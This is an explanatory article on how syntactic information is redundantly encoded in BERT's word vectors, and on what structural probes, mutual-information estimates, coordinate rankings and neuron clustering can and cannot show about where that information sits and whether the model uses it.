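# Redundant syntax in BERT's representations, and what a single probe can miss

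## Background: BERT's word vectors, parse trees and probes

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google published in 2018. For each word of a sentence, it computes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two versions. A small trained model called a probe can recover much of the sentence's grammatical structure from these vectors. Several parts of a vector carry the same information about that structure, so a probe may read one part while BERT's later layers depend on another. A good probe can still establish that the structure is present, but this redundancy undermines the conclusions people often draw from probes about where the structure is and whether the model uses it.

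BERT is far from the frontier of language modelling, but much of what researchers know about grammar inside language models still comes from studying it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in models of BERT's general type. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%.

### BERT-base

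*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the model in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, 110 million adjustable weights and vectors of 768 numbers; BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each number in a vector is a coordinate, which some papers call a "neuron" or "dimension".

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. An embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and adds two more to it, one for the token's position and one for which of two input passages it belongs to. At this stage the word "saw" gets the same token vector whether it means a tool or a glance. The 12 layers then work the context in. Each layer has two steps: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other words on both sides, and a feed-forward network, which works on each word's vector separately.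 Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, write the two steps out in full. Slightly simplified, with h for a word's vector as it enters the layer, they are:

h′ = N(h + A(h))

h″ = N(h′ + F(h′))

A is attention (which also takes in the other words' vectors), F is the feed-forward network and N is a normalisation step. The plus signs mean that a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed gain and shift to each one. This rescales what earlier layers added but deletes almost none of it.

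Information can therefore stay in the stream for many layers. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* that this design favours layers that compute small differences and let most of the information through. BERT-base has 13 sets of vectors to probe, counting the embedding layer, and neighbouring sets probably overlap a good deal.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had BERT predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT also had to judge whether one passage actually followed another. Neither task involves a parse tree, but grammar can still help. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who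 went to the store was out of food", which contains the misleading string "the store was out of food". A model that links "was" to "chef" has a better chance of predicting how the story continues.

### Parse trees

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to its head, the word it depends on, up to a single root, usually the main verb. Parse depth is the number of edges, or links, from a word up to the root. Parse distance is the number of edges on the path between two words.

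"The girl saw the boy with the telescope" has two possible parse trees. "With" attaches to "saw" if the girl looked through the telescope, and to "boy" if the boy was holding it.

| Word | Depth, "with" under "saw" | Depth, "with" under "boy" | Distance to "with", under "saw" | Distance to "with", under "boy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| girl | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
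| the | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| boy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| with | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| telescope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only one edge moves, but the three words of "with the telescope" each sink by one level, and 15 of the sentence's 28 pairs of words change their distance by one edge. The phrase comes closer to "the boy" and moves away from "the girl" and "saw". For instance, "telescope" goes from three edges away from "boy" to two, and from two edges away from "saw" to three. Because the tree changes while the words and their order stay the same, ambiguous sentences are good test material. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) builds several test sets from them, including one on this pattern.

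The numbers in the table depend on the annotation scheme, here Stanford Dependencies, in which a preposition is the head of its noun. In Universal Dependencies, the other common scheme, "telescope" would attach directly to "saw" or "boy", and "with" would attach to "telescope". In both schemes, the sentence is ambiguous because the phrase can attach to either "saw" or "boy".

### Linear, structural and non-linear probes

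To build a probe, researchers freeze BERT, run it on sentences whose parse trees they already have, and train a small model to predict a fact about the tree from the vectors. Where BERT has split a word into fragments, they usually average the fragments' vectors. The simplest kind of probe is linear. To predict parse depth, it would multiply each of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector h by its own weight, add up the results, and add a constant, which can be written as w · h + b. The weights w define one direction in the 768-dimensional space. Changing the vector at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the probe's output.

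A tree is a matter of pairs, though, and Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for pairs. Their structural probe predicts the parse distance between words i and j as

||B(h_i − h_j)||²

where h_i and h_j are the two words' vectors and B is a matrix with k rows and 768 columns. The probe takes the difference between the vectors, maps it linearly into a space of k dimensions, and measures the squared length of the result. Training adjusts B to shrink the absolute gap between that number and the true distance, over all pairs of words in each sentence. The depth version needs only one word: it predicts parse depth as ||Bh_i||², with a B of its own.

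Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distance worked better than plain distance. Part of the reason is geometric. In the tree where "with" hangs from "saw", the words "girl", "boy" and "with" are each one edge from "saw" and two edges from one another. Plain distances cannot match this, because any two of the three words would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "saw". Squared distances match it if "saw" is at (0, 0, 0) and its neighbours are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), since the squared distance between any two neighbours is then 1 + 1 = 2.

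Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text with parse trees. To turn predicted distances into a tree, they linked all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible. They then calculated the share of true edges that this tree contained, ignoring direction, which is known as the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). The probe recovered 79.8% of edges from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large. The depth version found the root of the sentence 88.0% of the time on BERT-base.

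As a baseline, linking every word to the next one gets 48.9%. The same probe got 59.8% on vectors from a network with random weights, which could mix information between words but had not been trained to do so. The remaining 20 points are hard to attribute to the probe itself. The result also held up when Vigneaux and colleagues reran the probe in 2026. BERT-base got 81.5% at its best point, half a layer beyond layer 7, while four other models, one with six billion weights, got 76.2% to 78.8%.

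The score is still a coarse measure. It depends on the corpus and the annotation scheme. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 56% to 67% for 13 structural probes on a Universal Dependencies corpus. The score also drops only slightly when a probe gets an ambiguous attachment wrong. The telescope sentence has seven edges, so a probe that attaches "with" to the wrong word still scores six out of seven, or 86%.

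Hewitt and Manning also varied k, the number of rows in B, which caps the matrix's rank, or the number of independent directions it can read. Accuracy rose with k but stopped improving beyond 64 or 128. Sixty-four is a twelfth of BERT-base's 768 dimensions. This result limits how many directions a probe needs to read the tree about as well as this kind of probe can. Syntax could still occupy more of the vector, because accuracy would level off at the same k even if a second set of 64 directions carried the same information.

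Some probes are not linear. Tucker and colleagues trained versions of the distance probe with two and three layers, using ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) later used a three-layer design on BERT-base. This probe passes the 768 coordinates through two ReLU layers of 1,024 units each and then a final layer that outputs depth or distance. It is small for a neural network but much larger than a structural probe. Its two ReLU layers hold about 1.8 million weights, while B at rank 64 has 49,152.

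More weights bring higher scores and an old worry, that the probe has learned to parse and would do well on any informative input. Hewitt and Manning readily granted that a deep probe would beat theirs. They wanted to test a strict hypothesis about the geometry of the vectors, and a flexible probe would have tested a looser one. White and colleagues found a way around the problem of size. They replaced the squared distance with

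2 − 2 exp(−||B(h_i − h_j)||² / 2σ²)

which is non-linear but trains no more weights than the original. On the multilingual version of BERT it raised the UUAS score in all six languages they tried, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They took this as evidence that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly. That may be right, but the new formula also flattens out at long distances and so concentrates the training on close pairs, which are the ones UUAS counts. The correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs went down slightly in English.

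### Present, located, used

People use probes to ask three different questions: whether a property is present in the vectors, where in the vectors it is, and whether the model uses it. The model uses a property if changing the encoded property would change the model's output.

Probes are good at detecting whether information is present. If a probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, and much better than it does on a sensible baseline, the information is there, though the probe may be relying partly on word order or word meaning as well as on the tree. Failure is less informative because, as Hewitt points out in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a probe can only show whether the model encodes something in a form that this probe can extract. Redundancy doesn't make information harder to detect, since a second copy gives the probe another chance to find it.

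Finding where a property is encoded is harder, because a probe's weights show one place from which it can be read but not how many others there are. Showing that the model uses the property is harder still. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that models use the encoding that structural probes detect. Testing this requires changing the vectors and observing the output, and Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies used such interventions. Even then, an edit made through a probe may change a copy of the property that later layers ignore.

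Redundant information is different from two things that resemble it. Suppose a vector has just two coordinates and must record whether "with" attaches to the verb or to the noun.

| Case | Attached to the verb | Attached to the noun | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Either coordinate alone |
| Distributed | (40, 41) | (40, 39) | Second minus first |
| Second coordinate irrelevant | (1, 7) | (−1, 7) | First coordinate alone |

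In the redundant case, linear probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) are all perfectly accurate. Since their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another, a probe's weights are not a reliable way to locate information.

In the distributed case, the 40 stands for a number that varies widely between sentences for unrelated reasons. Another sentence might give (−12, −11) for the verb and (−12, −13) for the noun. The difference between the coordinates distinguishes verb from noun exactly, even though each coordinate alone is almost useless. In BERT, such a combination could involve dozens of coordinates, and it could also be non-linear. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) meant the verb while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) meant the noun, no linear probe could tell the two apart, but a small ReLU probe could.

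An irrelevant coordinate contains no information about the property, either alone or combined with the others. The 7, for example, might record the length of the sentence. Deleting an irrelevant coordinate does not hurt a probe's performance, but neither does deleting the second coordinate in the redundant case, so deletion alone cannot distinguish the two. Training a new probe on only the coordinate in question can, because that probe will succeed if the coordinate is redundant and fail if it is irrelevant. In the distributed case, deleting either coordinate prevents a probe from recovering the property.

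Real vectors can mix all of this. For example, the verb's vector might be (1, 41, 40) and the noun's (−1, 39, 40). The first coordinate holds one copy of the answer, and the second minus the third gives another, though neither of those two coordinates is much use alone. A search that checked one coordinate at a time would find the first copy and miss the second.

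## Measuring repeated syntactic information inside one layer

A probe that succeeds on a whole vector doesn't show how many times the vector encodes the answer. One way to find out is to split the vector in two, measure how much information about the parse tree is in each half, and compare the sum with the amount in the whole vector. Tucker and colleagues did this with BERT in 2022, using mutual information to measure the overlap, before they introduced their dropout probes, which learn from randomly masked vectors.

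### Mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For parse depth, D, it is

H(D) = −Σ p(d) ln p(d)

where p(d) is the share of words at depth d. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin has ln 2 = 0.69 nats (which is one bit), and a quantity with 16 equally likely values has ln 16 = 2.77. In the telescope sentence, with "with" under "saw", one word has depth 0, three have depth 1, three have depth 2 and one has depth 3. The depth of a randomly picked word therefore has an entropy of 1.26 nats.

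Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from knowing another:

I(Z;D) = H(D) − H(D|Z)

Here Z is the word's vector, and H(D|Z) is the uncertainty about depth that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is zero if the vector carries no information about depth, and reaches its maximum, H(D), if the vector determines depth. It covers every kind of dependence, including the non-linear kinds that a linear probe misses, and adding coordinates to Z never lowers it.

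### The split-half test

Tucker and colleagues split word vectors from layer 4 into two halves, Z1 (coordinates 1 to 384) and Z2 (coordinates 385 to 768). If the halves carried entirely separate information about depth (D), I(Z1;D) and I(Z2;D) would add up to I(Z;D), the full vector's mutual information with depth. A larger sum means that some of the information is in both halves.

They ran the test on three models, using the first 5,000 examples of the Penn Treebank. "Mask" is the original BERT-base, "QA" is a version further trained to answer questions, and "NLI" is a version further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The last column below is the sum of the two halves minus the whole.

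| Model | I(Z1;D) | I(Z2;D) | I(Z;D) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| QA | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| NLI | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The first three columns give estimates in nats, averaged over five runs. Their standard deviations are below 0.2, so differences between runs cannot explain an excess of two nats. The other half adds at most 0.1 nats to what the better half already provides.

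### Redundancy minus synergy

The excess mixes two things. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split what two sources reveal about a label into four parts: redundancy R, which either source provides; unique information U1 and U2, which only one of them provides; and synergy S, which appears only when someone combines them. For the two halves of a vector,

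I(Z1;D) = R + U1

I(Z2;D) = R + U2

I(Z;D) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves R − S. The unique parts cancel.

Two toy cases show the extremes. In both, each half of a vector is one bit and the label is a fair coin flip. In the first case, both bits are copies of the label, so either one determines it and the excess is positive. In the second, the bits are independent coin flips and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each bit alone gives no information about the label, but together they determine it, so the excess is negative. The third row of this table combines the two cases. Its label has two independent parts, and the vector stores one as a bit copied into both halves and the other as the XOR of two bits, one in each half.

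| Case | I(Z1;D) | I(Z2;D) | I(Z;D) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | +ln 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | ln 2 | −ln 2 |
| Both | ln 2 | ln 2 | 2 ln 2 | 0 |

The excess can therefore be zero even when there is a lot of redundancy. If the excess is positive, redundancy must be at least that large, because synergy cannot be negative. Any synergy between the halves of BERT's vectors would mean that the table understates their redundancy.

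Researchers disagree about how to measure R and S separately. For each value of the label, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then average these minimums. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture redundancy and finds no agreement on a replacement. If the label is a pair of independent coin flips and each half of the vector records one of them, Williams and Beer's measure gives ln 2 of redundancy, although the halves have nothing in common, and an offsetting ln 2 of synergy. The excess is correctly zero in this case, and it avoids the problem because it uses only ordinary mutual information.

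The method does not extend well to finer splits. With three sources, the corresponding quantity has the same value when the sources are copies of one bit as when the label depends on the XOR of all three, so its sign no longer distinguishes redundancy from synergy. The full decomposition has more than 5 × 10²² terms for just eight sources, far fewer than the 768 coordinates in BERT-base.

### How MINE produces an estimate

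Nobody can calculate I(Z;D) exactly for BERT, because that would require the full probability distribution of its vectors. Tucker and colleagues estimated it with MINE, a method that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, had introduced. MINE trains a small network, T, to tell real pairs of a vector and a depth from mismatched ones:

1. Draw a batch of real pairs, each with a word's vector and that word's depth.
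2. Shuffle the depths, so that each vector gets the depth of some other word.
3. Have T give every real and every shuffled pair a score.
4. Compute V = (average of T over the real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over the shuffled pairs).
5. Adjust the weights of T to raise V, and repeat with new batches until V stops rising. The final V is the estimate.

With unlimited data, V cannot exceed the true mutual information, and the best possible T reaches it. In the copied-bit example, real pairs always match, while shuffled pairs match half the time. If T gives every match a score of c and every mismatch a hugely negative score, then V = c − ln(½e^c) = ln 2, the true mutual information. If vector and depth were independent, real and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution, and no T could get V above zero.

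Tucker and colleagues used a network that passes the vector and the depth through separate linear layers of 64 units, joins the results, and feeds them through two ReLU layers of 1,024 units to a single output. It has about 1.2 million weights. They trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32.

The paper's appendix prints the formula for V without the logarithm. As printed, the formula always gives a value at least one nat below the true information. If the paper had used it, the true information would be at least 3.8 nats, which would require about 45 equally likely depths, so the missing logarithm is presumably a misprint.

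### How far to trust the excess

Tucker and colleagues call their estimates conservative because MINE maximises a lower bound. Underestimating the information in the two halves would be harmless, since it would make the excess too small. But if T failed to capture some of the information in all 768 coordinates, I(Z;D) would be too low and the excess too high.

An estimate of mutual information could easily be less accurate for the whole vector than for each half, because the whole vector has twice as many dimensions. Gowri, Lun and colleagues, in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, report that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows unfavourably with the number of dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, also report that common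 estimators perform poorly in high dimensions and that no estimator is good for every finite dataset.

However, the entropy of D sets a minimum on the redundancy. Whatever the estimate for the whole vector, redundancy is at least I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D) − H(D). For the Mask model, the information in the two halves adds up to 4.8 nats. If the halves didn't overlap, the whole vector would have to carry 4.8 nats about depth, which would require at least 122 different depths. Newspaper sentences do not have trees that deep, so the halves must overlap. If H(D) were 3 nats, the equivalent of 20 equally likely depths, the minimum redundancy would be 1.8 nats for Mask, 2.5 for QA and 2.0 for NLI.

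This argument requires that the estimates for the halves not be too high, which MINE does not guarantee. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that MINE's estimates from finite samples are neither upper nor lower bounds, because MINE takes the logarithm of a sample average. In the copied-bit example, if only one of the four shuffled pairs in a batch happens to match, V is ln 4, twice the true value. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the average inside the logarithm can be unstable. Even with the ideal T, scaled so that this average should be 1, its variance over n shuffled pairs is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information. For 2.8 nats and 32 pairs, that gives a standard deviation of at least about 0.7. Averaging over many batches reduces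 the noise but not the upward bias from taking the logarithm of each small batch's average.

Overfitting could also push the estimates up. A network with 1.2 million weights can memorise some of its training pairs, and Tucker and colleagues mention no held-out sentences for this step. The estimates look rather high. A whole-number quantity needs a standard deviation of about four or more to have 2.8 nats of entropy, which seems a lot for parse depth in newspaper text. Tucker and colleagues did not report H(D), which would have been an easy check. Still, an error that raised all three estimates by half a nat would raise the excess by only half a nat.

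No theorem guarantees that MINE's estimate is accurate. Belghazi and colleagues derived how many samples MINE needs for a given accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found a mistake in the proof. They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a lower bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. This limit is a serious obstacle when the true mutual information is in the hundreds, but not when it is 2.8.

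Song and Ermon proposed a more practical check, which tests whether an estimator satisfies properties that mutual information must have. Discarding part of the input should never raise the estimate, and Tucker and colleagues' results pass this test, since no half scores higher than the whole. Two independent copies of a problem should also give twice the information of one, but Song and Ermon found that estimators of MINE's type fail this test on images when the mutual information is high. The split-half test relies on a similar property, because an estimator that levelled off too early would produce an excess even for halves with separate information. Running MINE on made-up labels with a known amount of overlap would show whether this happens at two or three nats.

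A deeper problem is that the test, taken literally, could hardly have failed. BERT always computes the same vectors for the same sentence, and two words in different contexts practically never share the same 384 numbers. In principle, half a vector therefore identifies the word and its sentence, and with them the parse tree. The true I(Z1;D) and I(Z2;D) must both be close to H(D), even for a BERT with random weights, because mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. The estimates are more interesting as a measure of what a network of this size can learn to extract from 5,000 examples. Read this way, they show that the network can get most of what it finds about depth from either half, which matters for probes because they are similar networks.

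The result also covers only one layer, one split and one property, and parse depth is partly predictable from the word itself. For example, "the" is rarely the root of a sentence, so if both halves of a vector identify the word as "the", they share information about depth even if neither encodes a tree. Running the same test on the embedding layer, which does not yet include context, would show how much of the overlap comes from word identity.

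The order of BERT's coordinates is arbitrary, so the first 384 are in effect a random half, and other random halves would probably give similar results. But finding the same information in both halves does not mean that BERT stored it twice. If an earlier layer adds a single number along a direction that has weight on all 768 coordinates, both halves contain that number. Rotating the space so that this direction becomes the first axis would put all of the information in one coordinate and remove the redundancy. The test can therefore show that a probe can use one part of the vector without the other, but not how many separate signals the vector contains.

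### Searching for the smallest informative set

Intrinsic probing is a less crude method than splitting a vector in half. It looks for the coordinates that carry a property, usually by searching for the smallest set from which a probe can predict it. Most of this work concerns morphosyntactic properties, such as the tense of a verb or the number, gender and case of a noun, which are simpler than a position in a parse tree.

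An exhaustive search is out of the question, because 768 coordinates have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. A greedy search starts with the single most informative coordinate, adds whichever one helps most in combination with it, and so on. Even that requires training 768 probes for the first step and 767 for the next, or more than 37,000 to select 50 coordinates. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to do it with one. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, to the vectors of the words with that value. Bayes' rule then turns the clouds into a classifier:

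p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ_v′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

A Gaussian lets us leave out coordinates without retraining. Deleting their entries from μ and their rows and columns from Σ gives the marginal Gaussian for the remaining coordinates.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT, which also has 768 coordinates. They compared it with fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. On average, adding coordinates brought little improvement beyond about 35 for BERT and about 10 for fastText. They scored each set by normalised mutual information, which divides the information by the entropy of the property, so that 1 means the coordinates fully determine the property. The best two fastText coordinates scored 0.306, about twice the score of BERT's best two. With 50 coordinates, the gap shrank to 0.053.

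BERT therefore spreads these properties more widely than fastText does, although some of its coordinates are very informative. Two of them largely separate past from present tense in English. The exact counts depend on the probe. Some coordinates don't follow a bell curve, and the Gaussian probe underestimates the information in these and may never select them.

Even if the 35 coordinates chosen by a greedy search are enough to predict a property, the other 733 may also contain information about it. The search only picks coordinates that add something to the ones it already has. If coordinate 500 is an exact copy of coordinate 12, the search picks one of them and leaves out the other, along with the irrelevant coordinates. As with deletions, the way to tell copies from irrelevant coordinates is to train a new probe on the coordinates that are left.

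Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, came close to doing that, although their goal was a better search method. They wanted a single probe that works on any subset of coordinates and does not assume that the coordinates' values follow a bell curve. In each training step, their method draws random subsets, sets all other coordinates to zero, and trains a linear probe to predict the property from what is left. It also learns which coordinates to draw more often. They tried both Poisson sampling, which includes each coordinate independently with its own probability, and conditional Poisson sampling, which first picks the size of the subset at random and then fills it.

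The tests covered 29 combinations of a language and a property, in six languages. When a greedy search chose the coordinates, the probe trained with conditional Poisson sampling did about as well as the Gaussian probe on small sets and far better on large ones. With 250 random coordinates, it averaged 0.54 in normalised mutual information, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary linear probe trained only on full vectors. The Gaussian probe scored −62, which means it gave high probability to wrong answers.

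For six of the combinations, including English number, Polish tense and Arabic case, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for every random subset. This takes hours instead of minutes, but it gives the best estimate of what a subset contains.

| Random coordinates | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

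A random third of the vector yields 86% of the information that a probe can get from the whole vector. If the greedy search had selected 35 coordinates for some property, a random set of 250 would contain only 11 or 12 of them on average. The coordinates that the search did not select clearly also carry information about the property.

These numbers also allow a second split-half test. Two separate random sets of 250 coordinates form a random set of 500, so the average excess is 0.70 + 0.70 − 0.79 = 0.61, or 61% of the property's entropy. The information estimates come from the probes' predictions on held-out data, so they are safer lower bounds than MINE's. Even if 500 coordinates determined the property completely, the excess would still be 0.70 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. This is stronger evidence of redundancy than the nats for parse depth because it shows what freshly trained linear probes can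 extract from separate parts of a vector. However, it concerns properties of single words, and multilingual BERT.

### What a ranking of coordinates measures

Many studies rank all coordinates by their importance for a property. They usually get the ranking from a probe, then test it by measuring how well the same probe does on the top 10, 50 or 100 coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a strong probe can get good results from a poor ranking.

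To separate the two, they combined probes and rankings from different methods. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe and another from the Gaussian method. The third used no probe and sorted coordinates by how much their average differs between, say, singular and plural words. They also tried each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly worst coordinates first, and a random order. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT.

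In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random order, and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In others, once the Gaussian probe had enough coordinates, it did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best rankings. In the rest, the linear probe had this advantage instead, because the Gaussian probe broke down on coordinates that did not follow a bell curve. When the linear probe could use only a few coordinates, it did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

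Redundancy helps explain why a bad ranking can do so little harm, since a probe can still recover the property from enough supposedly poor coordinates. Memorisation also plays a part. When Antverg and Belinkov assigned labels to words at random, the Gaussian probe predicted them better than the linear one did, so part of its accuracy comes from memorising words. The rankings are still not arbitrary, because in most combinations the probe did better with a ranking in its proper order than in reverse, and the top 100 coordinates of the three rankings overlapped more than chance would predict.

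Overlap between coordinates makes any single ranking hard to interpret. A linear probe can divide its weight between two near-copies in any proportion, so their ranks are partly arbitrary. The greedy Gaussian method selects one and ranks the other lower. Comparing averages ranks the two close together, which reflects their similarity but fills the top of the list with near-copies. Grouping correlated coordinates before ranking them would avoid some of these problems.

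Antverg and Belinkov also checked which ranking finds the coordinates the model uses. They shifted the top-ranked coordinates of a word towards the average for a different value, for example from singular to plural, and ran the remaining layers. They counted a success when the model output the right word in the wrong form. For Spanish number in layer 12, the ranking by averages succeeded in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for the linear ranking and 16% for the Gaussian one. It had usually done worse than both when the rankings were evaluated with probes.

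Setting coordinates to zero worked much worse than shifting them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates produced the right word in the wrong form 37% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 never did. In most combinations, about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed without affecting the output. This could be because the vector holds intact copies of the information elsewhere, or because later layers hardly use the zeroed coordinates.

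## Redundancy across neurons, layers and attention heads

The tests so far examined one layer at a time. BERT-base has 13 sets of vectors, and a probe trained on layer 7 may be using information that is also in layers 6 and 8. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) compared all 13 sets, and did the same for XLNet-base, a model of similar size with a different training task. They counted each coordinate in each layer as a separate neuron, so BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

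### Comparing whole layers

Dalvi and colleagues first ran about 44,000 tokens of the Penn Treebank through each model and compared the layers with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose X is a table of one layer's vectors, with a row for each word and a column for each coordinate, and Y is the same table for another layer. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ||XᵀY||² / (||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY||)

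where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. XᵀY records how strongly each coordinate of one layer varies with each coordinate of the other. CKA is 1 if the two layers differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale, and 0 if no coordinate in one layer correlates with any coordinate in the other.

Adjacent layers were very similar, especially low in the network, except for the last pair, layers 11 and 12. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that the final layer is specialised for the training task, while the layers below it hold more general linguistic information.

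CKA reveals little about syntax in particular, because high-variance directions dominate it. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has ten directions of its own with a variance of 1. Their CKA is 10,000 / 10,010, or 0.999, even though ten of the eleven directions in each layer are uncorrelated with the other layer. If parse depth were encoded in those ten directions, CKA would not show the difference.

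### Clustering neurons

For a finer comparison, Dalvi and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that rise and fall together from word to word. They defined the distance between two neurons as

1 − |correlation|

so that two neurons are close if one predicts the other well, even with the sign reversed. They then merged neurons into clusters, step by step, using average linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters as the average distance between their members. Merging stopped at a threshold. Finally, they kept one random neuron from each cluster, threw the rest away, and trained linear classifiers on what was left.

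They used 11 tasks. Four involve labeling individual words: part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, CCG supertagging (which gives each word one of 1,272 categories describing what it can combine with) and chunking (which marks short phrases). For the other seven, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, they used versions of the model trained further on each task.

With a threshold of 0.7, an average of 1,488 of BERT's 9,984 neurons remained. Accuracy averaged 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the full set, so 85% of the neurons could go at practically no cost. For the word-level tasks, the share was 92%:

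| Task | Neurons kept | Accuracy, all 9,984 neurons | Accuracy, one neuron per cluster | Accuracy, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 792 | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Semantic tags | 789 | 92.0% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| CCG supertags | 792 | 89.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Chunking | 795 | 94.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

BERT and XLNet have almost identical figures on the same tasks, at 92% for the four word-level tasks and 85% for all 11. Dalvi and colleagues report a higher figure for XLNet, 92%, only because their XLNet average covers just the word-level tasks, while their BERT average covers all 11.

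The result shows that the classifiers did not need the discarded neurons, but the neurons in a cluster are not necessarily copies of each other. A threshold of 0.7 allows an average correlation of only 0.3, and two neurons with that correlation share 9% of their variance.

The number of neurons kept is close to 768, the number of coordinates in a single layer, and it changes little as the threshold goes from 0.6 (about 870 clusters) to 0.8 (about 760). Many clusters may therefore consist of the same coordinate at different layers. The residual stream would produce this pattern, because each layer adds something to each coordinate and passes the sum to the same coordinate in the next layer. Keeping one neuron per cluster would then mean keeping about one layer's worth of coordinates, which would explain why the classifiers do about as well as they do on a good single layer. This is a guess,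 because Dalvi and colleagues did not report which coordinates were clustered together, but it would be easy to check.

Dalvi and colleagues reported which layers the clusters came from, using a stricter threshold of 0.3. At this threshold, the average correlation within a cluster is at least 0.7, and the word-level tasks keep about 2,560 neurons. About 95% of the clusters lay within one layer or in adjacent layers. Some of these may contain only one neuron, and so lie within one layer by definition, since Dalvi and colleagues do not mention excluding such clusters. Still, strong correlations between distant layers seem to be rare.

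If the guess about coordinates is right, the 85% mostly reflects repetition across layers and is weak evidence of redundancy within a layer. Clustering can also miss redundancy because it compares neurons only in pairs. In the split-half test, each half of a vector was informative about parse depth, but the halves could encode it in different combinations of coordinates, with no single coordinate in one half resembling any in the other.

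### Single layers and small sets of neurons

Dalvi and colleagues also asked how much of the network a given task needs. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer and compared it with one trained on all 13 layers. They called a layer redundant for a task if its classifier reached 99% of the all-layer classifier's accuracy. They then ranked all 9,984 neurons by their weights in a classifier and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 97% of the full performance.

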